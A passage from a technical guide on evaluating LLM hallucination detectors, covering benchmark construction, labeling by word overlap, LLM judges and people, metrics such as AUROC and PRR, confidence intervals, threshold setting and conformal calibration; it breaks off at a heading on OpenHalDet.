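The questions should resemble those the detector will handle in use, and any documents in the prompt should be of similar length. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark in which models answer from supplied documents of up to 94,000 characters. All six detectors tested did worse once the document exceeded 5,000 characters. A fine-tuned classifier's F1 score fell from 0.73 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on those over 5,000, and an LLM judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. If the test is meant to measure what a model remembers, the builder should also check that the prompt doesn't contain the answer, as it does in some well-known corpora.

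The choice of questions also affects the base rate of errors. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer the same 300 questions. The models got 30% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, compared with 72% of those from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

When errors are rare, a builder can select questions likely to produce them. TRIVIA+ kept questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, and 35% of the final answers contained errors. This saves annotators' time, but the error rate no longer matches real use, and the selection can miss subtle errors in answers that closely resemble the reference.

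### Letting the tested model write the answers

Some benchmarks include wrong answers that a model wrote on request. These are much easier to detect than mistakes a model makes without being asked to. The table gives F1 scores from the TRIVIA+ study.

| Test set | Origin of the errors | SelfCheckGPT | LLM judge | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.996 |
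| RAGTruth | Unprompted | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| TRIVIA+ | Unprompted | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

F1 depends on the base rate, which is 50% in HaluEval and lower in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, so the F1 scores are not strictly comparable. But the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 99.6% on HaluEval to 87.4% on RAGTruth and 72.7% on TRIVIA+. Errors that a model was told to write may differ from right answers in style or length, and Dahlem and colleagues found that length alone nearly separates the two in HaluEval. The labels can also be wrong, because a model told to write a false answer sometimes writes a true one.

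The tested model should therefore write its own answers, and every detector should score the same ones. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues generate one main answer and five samples per question and store them with the token probabilities and hidden states. Each detector then uses the stored data that its level of access allows, so none benefits from happening to get easier answers.

### Two meanings of "wrong"

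The builder has to decide what counts as an error before labeling anything. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two criteria. An answer fails reference faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. It fails factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood, such as a wrong date. The criteria give these labels for answers to "Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?", with "Paris" as the reference:

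| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | right | right |
| "Paris, during a World's Fair" | wrong | right |
| "Paris, in December" | wrong | wrong |
| "Lyon" | wrong | wrong |

The two criteria differ only when an answer adds a true detail that is not in the reference, but verbose models do this constantly. Faithfulness suits a summary or an answer based on retrieved text, where the reference is a whole document, but it makes little sense when the reference is a single word.

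### Labeling by word overlap

ROUGE-L, the most common automatic label in older studies, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $r$, then precision is $\ell/n$, recall is $\ell/r$, and the usual F-measure is

$$F = \frac{2\ell}{n+r}.$$

An answer is labelled correct if $F$ reaches a cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.5. When the reference is one word, a correct answer of $n$ words that contains it scores $2/(n+1)$, so it is labelled wrong at the 0.5 cut-off if it has four or more words, and at the 0.3 cut-off if it has six or more.

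Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give an example of each of the main ways in which ROUGE-L fails.

| Question | Reference | Answer | $F$ | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | A 12-word sentence ending in "1813" | 0.15 | wrong, should be right |
| What does a topographic map show? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | wrong, should be right |
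| How many episodes did a season have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.5 | right, should be wrong |

The penalty for long answers is the most common of these failures. Scoring by recall alone removes the penalty, but then "Paris or Lyon" counts as fully correct.

Adjusting the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. On the answers collected by Valjakka and colleagues, the best cut-offs for $F$ were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual values. At those levels, ROUGE-L rejected fewer long correct answers but accepted many wrong ones.

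Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE-L in their study of effective rank, where most answers are a few words long, and compare it to marking a short-answer exam by keywords. This is reasonable when answers are short. When Janiak and colleagues put five short example answers in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% according to ROUGE-L and 29.2% according to an LLM judge. Mistral 7B, prompted without examples, often gave long answers despite the instruction to be brief, and its accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge.

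### Labeling by LLM judge

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a label. To measure how well judges agree with people, Valjakka and colleagues used Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two labelers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0.

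One person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven judges then labeled the same answers using different prompts, including one for faithfulness to the reference and one for factual correctness. The table shows kappa for five of the judges, given as a range across the three models that wrote the answers.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 |
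| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.57 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23–0.37 | 0.22–0.47 |

A second person reached 0.81 on 300 of the answers. ROUGE-L reached 0.35–0.47 with cut-offs chosen on separate answers, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, reached 0.32–0.49. An NLI model that accepted an answer only if the reference entailed it scored at most 0.05, because a one- or two-word reference rarely entails a full sentence.

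Even a capable judge can do barely better than chance. GPT-5.4 had its lowest kappa, 0.02, when it judged Mistral's 300 answers with the faithfulness prompt. It marked 297 as hallucinations, although 147 of the 300 were right, and it agreed with the annotator on 52% of the answers, where chance would give 51%. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same prompt much more leniently, so using a strong model does not guarantee that the labels mean what the builder intended.

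True extra details in the answers caused many of these mistakes. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations, the share of correct answers that the judge marked wrong fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The most important rule in the judge's prompt is that details in an answer that are missing from the reference count as errors only if they are false. Longer instructions with the same rule did not consistently improve the results.

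Small models remain risky as judges even with the right prompt. Llama 3 8B missed 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers. When the reference omits a detail, any judge asked about facts has to rely on what it learned in training, so it can accept a false detail that it would have written itself.

### Labeling by people

People also make mistakes, especially with long documents. After two rounds of training, a single TRIVIA+ annotator was right about 77% of the time, but when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. In the first round of labeling, two people labeled each item. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two voted. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of disagreements, to find the weakest annotators. They dropped those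 annotators and collected three votes per item. An LLM judge matched the final labels 74.9% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of one trained person.

Short trivia answers are easier to label, and kappas of about 0.8 between annotators are typical. But agreement only shows that the annotators applied the same rule. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) told their annotators to compare each answer with the reference and not to research anything, whereas Valjakka and colleagues let theirs look facts up. The two groups could follow their instructions and still label the same answer differently.

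### How the label changes a detector's score

Janiak and colleagues measured how the choice of label affects the results of published methods. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, then labelled the answers once using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

They first compared both with people, on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Three annotators judged each answer.

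| Label | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

These figures imply that 70 of the 200 answers were wrong. Both methods found 67 of the 70, but ROUGE-L also marked 100 correct answers as wrong, compared with 24 for the judge. Part of the paper's discussion wrongly attributes high precision to ROUGE-L and higher recall to the judge. The abstract describes the result for ROUGE-L correctly.

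The sample also exaggerates ROUGE-L's weakness, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately favored answers on which the two methods disagreed. But even across all of Mistral's answers, ROUGE-L's precision averaged only 0.63 against the judge's labels, so more than a third of the answers it labeled as errors were right by the judge's labels.

Relabeling had very different effects on different models. The table shows AUROCs for the two extremes, both without example answers in the prompt.

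| Score | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's AUROC fell by 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because both treat zero as the baseline, while chance is an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's margin over chance shrank by about three quarters.

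For Llama, replacing ROUGE-L with the judge raised the scores of perplexity and semantic entropy by about 0.01 on average over the three datasets. The illusion in the paper's title is therefore strongest when a wordy model is graded against short references. In that setting, the number of tokens in the answer beat every published method when the labels came from ROUGE-L.

### Length as a baseline

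Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer and more varied in length even by the judge's labels, so the link between length and error is not only a result of flawed labels. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore and 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Without examples, the AUROC of average length fell to 0.68 and 0.645.

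Some detectors may be measuring answer length indirectly. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy was less correlated with length, at 0.44 and 0.63. These correlations don't prove that EigenScore detects only length, because an uncertain model might produce answers that are both longer and more varied in meaning. Comparing answers of similar length would help to separate the effect of length from that of variation in meaning.

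Janiak and colleagues also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information. With ROUGE-L labels, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. A builder could therefore raise a benchmark score by making the model repeat itself.

### When labels and detectors share a bias

Santilli and colleagues explain why some labeling errors are much more harmful than others. Let $a$ be the share of answers labeled right that really are right, and $b$ the share labeled wrong that really are wrong. If the labeling errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, their result simplifies to

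$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.74, and one of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Every detector looks worse, but their order stays the same as long as $a+b$ is greater than 1.

Label errors can change the ranking of detectors when the same property affects both the labels and the scores. Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each are long. A detector that uses only length, giving long answers a higher error score than short ones, has a true AUROC of 0.5. If ROUGE-L marks the 50 long right answers as wrong, the answers labeled right are 50 short ones, and those labeled wrong are 100 long ones and 50 short ones. The detector scores the 100 long answers above every answer labeled right and gives the 50 short ones the same score, so its measured AUROC is $(100 + 25)/150 = 0.83$.

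Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using eight uncertainty scores, seven labeling methods, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets. The scores ranked differently depending on the labeling method. Length did well when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but came last when they came from an LLM judge or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check consistency. Those two methods agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 answers.

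Length's last place seems to conflict with the respectable AUROCs that Janiak and colleagues found for it when a judge supplied the labels. The prompts may explain the difference, because Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which probably made length vary less. The amount of real information in length therefore has to be measured for each test set.

If an LLM judge makes the labels, a detector built on a similar LLM will tend to make the same mistakes. One detector tested on TRIVIA+ was essentially the judge itself with three examples added to its prompt. Its F1 score was 0.93 with the judge's labels but only 0.69 with human labels. The score of a fine-tuned classifier changed much less, from 0.71 with the judge's labels to 0.66 with human labels. A detector that prompts an LLM for a verdict therefore needs a test set labeled by people, or at least by an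 unrelated model.

### Treating refusals

A model that answers "I don't have enough information" has not stated anything false, but it has not answered the question either. The studies treat such refusals in three ways, and the choice can change the error rate a great deal. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included examples. The table shows the error rate that each treatment would give for this set of responses.

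| Treatment of refusals | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | Janiak and colleagues | 71% |
| Leave out | Li and colleagues | 64% |
| Count with right answers | *CHORD* | 52% |

Counting refusals as errors mixes error detection with refusal detection. A detector can then raise its score by recognising phrases such as "I cannot provide", which users can spot without help. Its score can also fall unfairly, because ten identical refusals have a semantic entropy of zero and look like a confident mistake. Counting refusals as correct answers avoids penalising expressions of uncertainty, but can also make the test easier if refusals are easy to recognise.

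Leaving refusals out is the cleanest way to test whether a detector finds false statements. The builder should then report how many were left out, because a model that refuses most questions leaves a small, unrepresentative set of answers. All three treatments require a judge that can return "refusal" as a separate label. A judge limited to "right" and "wrong" is more likely to mark uncertainty as error.

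### Splitting the data

A trained detector needs three sets of answers. The builder trains it on the training set, chooses the layer, cut-off and other settings on the validation set, and leaves the test set untouched until the end. Li and colleagues put 60% of the answers in the training set, 20% in the validation set and 20% in the test set, and keep the share of errors the same in each. An untrained detector also needs a validation set if the builder has to choose settings for it.

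All answers to one question should stay in the same set, so that a probe can't score well by recognising questions from the training data. TRIVIA+ also avoids sharing retrieved documents between the training and validation sets.

If there is money for only a few human labels, most of them should go to the test set. Changing about 15% of the training labels lowered the fine-tuned classifier's F1 score on TRIVIA+ only from 0.66 to 0.63–0.64. Errors in the test labels, however, distort the comparison between methods. A larger test set with the same bias narrows the confidence intervals but does not correct this distortion.

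### Checks before using the test set

1. **Hand-check a sample of the labels.** Draw perhaps 100 answers at random from those labeled right and 100 from those labeled wrong, and have two people judge them by the intended criterion without seeing the existing labels. The shares they confirm are estimates of $a$ and $b$ in the formula above. Then compare the lengths of the mislabeled answers with the rest. If the mislabeled ones are much longer, the errors are not independent of length, and the formula does not apply.
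2. **Include a length baseline.** Report the AUROC of the answer's length and, for methods that sample, of the average length of the samples. If a detector does not clearly beat both, length may be a cheaper way to get the same result.
3. **Test on unseen datasets.** Keep at least one whole dataset out of training and validation, and choose every setting without its labels, which Orgad and colleagues' transfer test did not do.

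## Scoring a detector and setting its threshold

A detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers has an AUROC of about 0.88 if the scores of errors and correct answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. The table shows this detector's results on 1,000 answers from a model that makes many errors and 1,000 from a model that makes few.

| | 300 errors | 50 errors |
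|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Correct answers flagged | 140 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are right | 63% | 17% |
| Errors accepted | 60 | 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9.7% | 1.3% |

The AUROC is the same in both columns, but with 50 errors a reviewer has to check almost six flagged answers to find one error. The accepted answers are still much more reliable than they would be without the detector, when 5% would be wrong.

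### Precision-recall curves

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors across test sets. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, and it requires every output to be labelled right or wrong, even though the quality of a translation or a biography is a matter of degree. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers have chosen the cut-off for "right" rather arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare.

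The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) measures how precise the flags remain as the threshold is lowered to catch more errors. It depends heavily on the base rate of errors, which is also the AUPRC of random guessing. Under the normal distributions assumed above, the example detector's AUPRC is about 0.78 when there are 300 errors and 0.41 when there are 50.

AUPRC can therefore rank two results differently from AUROC. Vashurin and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on English biographies in which 20.5% of the claims were false, and measured an AUROC of 0.74 and an AUPRC of 0.46. On Russian biographies from another model, with 58.6% false claims, the AUROC was lower, at 0.67, but the AUPRC was 0.80.

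*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not generally better than AUROC for comparing models, although it is often recommended when errors are rare. AUPRC can also favor improvements for groups in which the positive class is more common. It is still informative when the test set has the same base rate as the application. AUPRC values also depend on which class a paper counts as positive. *LoRU* (2026) uses correct answers as the positive class, so its values are not comparable with those of studies that use errors.

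### Accuracy after rejection

In the example with 300 errors, discarding the 380 flagged answers raises accuracy from 70% to 90.3%. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) averages the accuracy of the remaining answers over all rejection rates. A random ranking has an AUARC equal to the model's accuracy, so a high value may only mean that the model is accurate. The curve is noisy at high rejection rates because few answers remain.

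The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for the model's accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area for the detector} - \text{area for a random ranking}}{\text{area for a perfect ranking} - \text{area for a random ranking}}.$$

PRR is 0 for a random ranking, 1 for a perfect one and negative for a ranking worse than random. In the TriviaQA results of Lin and colleagues, the degree measure had a lower AUARC with LLaMA-13B than with LLaMA 2 but a higher PRR, at (85.3 − 61.2)/(87.0 − 61.2) = 0.93 compared with 0.83. PRR also works with graded quality, such as the share of correct claims in a biography, but it averages over rejection rates that a service may never use.

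### Calibration error

AUROC, AUPRC and PRR do not measure calibration, so it has to be measured separately. Suppose a detector sorts 200 answers into four groups of 50.

| Predicted chance of error | Errors found | Actual error rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 8% | 3 points |
| 15% | 12 | 24% | 9 points |
| 30% | 8 | 16% | 14 points |
| 50% | 26 | 52% | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is the average difference weighted by group size, here 7 points. The maximum calibration error is the largest difference, here 14 points. Both depend on how the builder groups the answers. With 50 answers per group, chance alone shifts an error rate of 16% by about 5 points, so even a perfectly calibrated detector would have a calibration error above zero.

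### A confidence interval for AUROC

An AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends mainly on the size of the rarer class. Hanley and McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982, which *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene activity, sets out. If $A$ is the measured AUROC and the test set has $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ correct answers, then

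$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_e-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_e\, n_c}},$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 on 500 answers, of which 150 are wrong. The standard error is 0.023, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from 0.75 to 0.85. If only 25 of the 500 answers are wrong, the standard error is 0.054 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.91. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many answers.

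The formula uses only the AUROC and the two counts, while DeLong's method uses the individual scores. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two on 40 datasets from drug research and found close agreement. The largest disagreements came from datasets with only eight and sixteen positive cases.

### When two methods cannot be told apart

When two detectors are tested on the same answers, their AUROCs tend to rise on an easy sample and fall on a hard one together, so the variance of the difference depends on their covariance. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives this variance as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. In the example with 150 errors, the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level depends on the correlation between the two AUROC estimates.

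| Correlation | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | 0.029 |

A builder can estimate this uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. The software package *pROC* draws a new sample from the test set with replacement, computes both AUROCs on it and records the difference. It repeats this 2,000 times by default and uses the spread of the differences to test whether the observed difference could be due to chance. If the test set has several answers or claims per question, the bootstrap should draw whole questions, as *LoRU* does, because answers to the same question are not independent.

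A bootstrap that keeps the labels fixed does not account for how unreliable they are. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that with a single LLM judge, the choice of judge and prompt can give the measured AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is larger than the sampling error in the example. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for each of several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit.

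### Choosing a threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Suppose a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions do no harm. The table gives the example detector's total harm over 1,000 answers at different thresholds, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Errors caught | Correct answers flagged | Cost with 300 errors | Cost with 50 errors |
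|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (flag nothing) | 0% | 1,500 | 250 |
| 50% | 4.6% | 782 | 169 |
| 80% | 20% | 440 | 240 |
| 90% | 34% | 391 | 352 |
| 100% (flag everything) | 100% | 700 | 950 |

With 300 errors, the threshold should be low enough to catch about 90% of them. With 50 errors, that threshold is worse than having no detector, and the best threshold catches only half the errors. A builder can make such a table from validation answers if their base rate of errors matches the application's, or if the builder reweights the counts to match it.

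If the detector gives calibrated probabilities, there is a simpler rule. Let a miss cost $M$ and a false alarm cost $F$. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds

$$\frac{F}{F+M},$$

which is 1/6, or about 17%, in this example. If a person reviews every flagged answer at cost $R$, the review also costs money when the flag is right, so the cut-off is $R/M$. Sometimes review capacity decides the matter. A team that can check 100 of every 1,000 answers should check the 100 with the highest scores.

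### Turning a score into a probability

Vashurin and colleagues compared several ways of using labeled answers to calibrate raw scores. Linear scaling only rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.7 need not mean a 70% probability. Binned calibration groups labeled answers by score and uses each group's average quality as the calibrated score.

Binning can change the order of the answers. In the four groups above, the actual error rate falls from 24% in the second group to 16% in the third, so binning would assign the third group a lower probability of error even though its raw scores are higher. Isotonic regression prevents this by never letting the probability fall as the raw score rises. Here it merges the second and third groups and gives both 20%. Vashurin and colleagues use a version that joins the merged values with sloping lines, which avoids long runs of ties. Binned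 and isotonic calibration both gave smaller errors than the simple scalings for almost all detectors, and isotonic calibration left PRR nearly unchanged.

Calibrated probabilities are valid only for the base rate of the labeled answers. If only the base rate changes, a correction is possible. Write $\pi$ for the old base rate and $\pi'$ for the new one. Then

$$\text{new odds of error} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

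In the first example, where 30% of answers are wrong, a flagged answer has a 63% chance of being wrong, or odds of 1.71. Lowering the base rate to 5% multiplies those odds by 0.123, giving 0.21, or a 17% chance. The correction fails if the detector also scores wrong or correct answers differently on the new questions.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods choose a threshold that limits how often a detector makes one kind of mistake, without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Suppose a builder has the scores of 99 correct answers and wants to flag no more than 10% of future correct answers. The threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the detector flags anything above it. If a new correct answer comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing above the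 threshold.

*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which looks for signals embedded in generated text, applies the same argument with a stricter threshold. It sets the threshold at the highest of 512 calibration scores from cases without a signal, so a new case without a signal has at most a 1/513 chance of exceeding it.

The necessary assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration answers and the new answer is equally likely. New kinds of questions, a new model version or a changed prompt can violate it. Dependence within the calibration data can also violate it. For example, twenty answers about one document provide less evidence than twenty about different documents.

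The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that gives more false alarms than the guarantee states. A builder may want 95% confidence that the chosen threshold's false-alarm rate is below a target, and this takes more data. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images cannot support such a guarantee at a rate of 1%. Even if the threshold is the highest of the 150 scores, there is a $0.99^{150} \approx 22\%$ chance that more than 1% of future normal cases exceed it. Reducing this chance to 5% takes 299 cases.

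To limit misses instead, the builder applies the same procedure to the scores of known errors. With 99 known errors, flagging every answer that scores at or above the tenth-lowest of their scores misses at most 10% of future errors on average. A detector that assigns random scores also satisfies this guarantee, by flagging about 90% of all answers. A conformal guarantee therefore does not replace a test of how well the detector separates errors from correct answers. It also does not limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends on the base rate.

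### Moving a threshold to new data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested detector thresholds on questions that differ from the calibration questions. They applied 19 detectors to answers from Llama 3 8B and, where access allowed, GPT-4o-mini. For each target share of errors to catch, from 0% to 100%, they set a threshold on 500 calibration answers and measured the share of errors it caught among 1,000 test answers. The average recall error is the average gap between the target share and the share caught. If a change of data puts every test score above every threshold, the detector catches 100% of errors whatever the target, so the average recall error is 0.5.

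The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of numbers are from tests on TriviaQA, and the last is from a test on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

| Detector | TriviaQA, set on TriviaQA | TriviaQA, set on Natural Questions | TriviaQA, set on GSM8K | GSM8K, set on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
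| Eigenvalue sum | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.191 | 0.185 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.216 |
| AttentionScore | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.261 | 0.288 |
| EigenScore | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 | 0.275 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.115 |

Thresholds transferred fairly well between the two sets of factual questions, but poorly between factual questions and mathematics. An EigenScore threshold set on mathematics problems would miss its target on trivia by about 30 percentage points on average. AttentionScore's large errors may come partly from answer length, because the formula Bakman and colleagues give sums the tokens' values without dividing by the number of tokens.

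Bakman and colleagues name semantic entropy, eccentricity and MARS (a weighted average of token log probabilities) as the only methods with consistently low errors. But in their results, the version of eccentricity that scores single answers also stayed below 0.10 throughout. LARS, a small network, had errors of 0.289 and 0.395 when thresholds for GPT-4o-mini were moved between mathematics and trivia, even though it was trained on 18,000 examples from all the relevant datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and GSM8K).

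A low average recall error shows only that the threshold catches the intended share of errors. The number of false alarms can still change, and even a detector with random scores would do well on this measure, so it should be read alongside AUROC or PRR.

### Altered prompts

Bakman and colleagues also measured how changing the prompts affected PRR. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the conversation had little effect, except that it lowered AttentionScore's PRR. Adding one or two typos per question also had little effect.

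Instructions to sound confident hurt the detectors more. Llama's instruction was to avoid hesitation and answer with conviction. GPT-4o-mini's instruction came from a 15-round automated search for one that lowered the performance of three detectors. It was to present every answer as indisputable, whether or not it was accurate. PRR fell on several datasets, especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. It fell less for methods that compare sampled answers.

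This matters in practice even without an attacker, because a company might ask its chatbot for a confident tone. A builder should therefore calibrate the detector with the final system prompt. PRR measures only the ranking of answers, so these tests don't show whether a threshold set before the change would still work.

### Scoring claims in long answers

To apply detectors for short answers to long ones, Bakman and colleagues split answers to 100 questions into claims and tried three approaches. The simplest scores each claim as an answer to the original question. The second has an LLM write a question that the claim answers, and scores the claim as an answer to that question. The third also has the model answer the new question. If the new answer agrees with the claim, the detector scores the new answer. Otherwise, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

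The third approach generally worked best and the first worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging their scores improved results further, but PRR remained clearly below its level on TriviaQA. The approach also requires a lot of generation, since a sampling-based detector needs 625 samples for a biography with 25 claims, five questions per claim and five sampled answers per question.

### Combining several scores

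Different detectors make different mistakes, so combining them can help. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labeled answers to put the detectors' scores on a common scale and, in some versions, to learn a weight for each. The values are PRRs.

| Method | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
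| Average of standardised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging raw scores works badly because the detector with the largest numbers dominates. Standardising the scores first helped on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini, but on GSM8K the average remained below the best single detector. A linear model on calibrated scores was better in three of the four cases and tied in the fourth. Its gains of 0.03 to 0.04 are modest given that it requires running every detector, but a builder would not know in advance which single detector is best.

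### Using an expensive detector only on doubtful answers

Running a detector that needs little computation first can save much of the computation a more accurate one requires. The method of Xue and colleagues, which consults a second model only on doubtful answers, needs two thresholds on the disagreement among the target model's samples and a third on the disagreement between the two models.

If the second model has $N_v$ parameters, the target model has $N_t$, and the system consults the second model on a share $p$ of questions, the added computation is roughly

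$$p\,\frac{N_v}{N_t}$$

times the original cost. Consulting a 70-billion-parameter model on 45% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers adds 4.5 times the original computation. Consulting a 13-billion-parameter model on all of a 70-billion-parameter model's answers adds only 0.19 times. More calls are not always better, though. When the second model was weaker than the target, performance peaked at an intermediate share of calls.

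A system with several thresholds has no single ROC curve, because different combinations of thresholds can give the same false-alarm rate but catch different numbers of errors. Xue and colleagues therefore used validation answers to find the combination that caught the most errors at each false-alarm rate, then tested those combinations on new questions. These combinations worked nearly as well as thresholds chosen with fresh answers to the test questions. All the questions came from the same dataset, so the experiment did not test a change of data like the one Bakman and colleagues studied.

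A second stage is especially useful when errors are rare. In the example with 50 errors, the first detector flags 40 errors and 190 correct answers. Suppose a second detector that needs more compute then checks only these 230 answers, catching 90% of the errors among them and wrongly flagging 10% of the correct answers. It flags 36 errors and 19 correct answers, so the share of flags that are right rises from 17% to 65%. The two stages together miss 14 errors, compared with 10 for the first detector alone, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises only from 1.3% to 1.5%.

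This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes. If both compare samples from the same model, the second will probably repeat many of the first one's false alarms. A second stage that uses different information, such as another model or a document search, is more likely to achieve the expected gain.

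## How the methods compare when tested side by side

Most results come from papers that introduce one of the competing methods. A few larger studies run many detectors on the same outputs, so differences in models, questions and labels affect the ranking less. None covers every family of detector, and the two largest have conflicting results on one dataset.

### OpenHalDet

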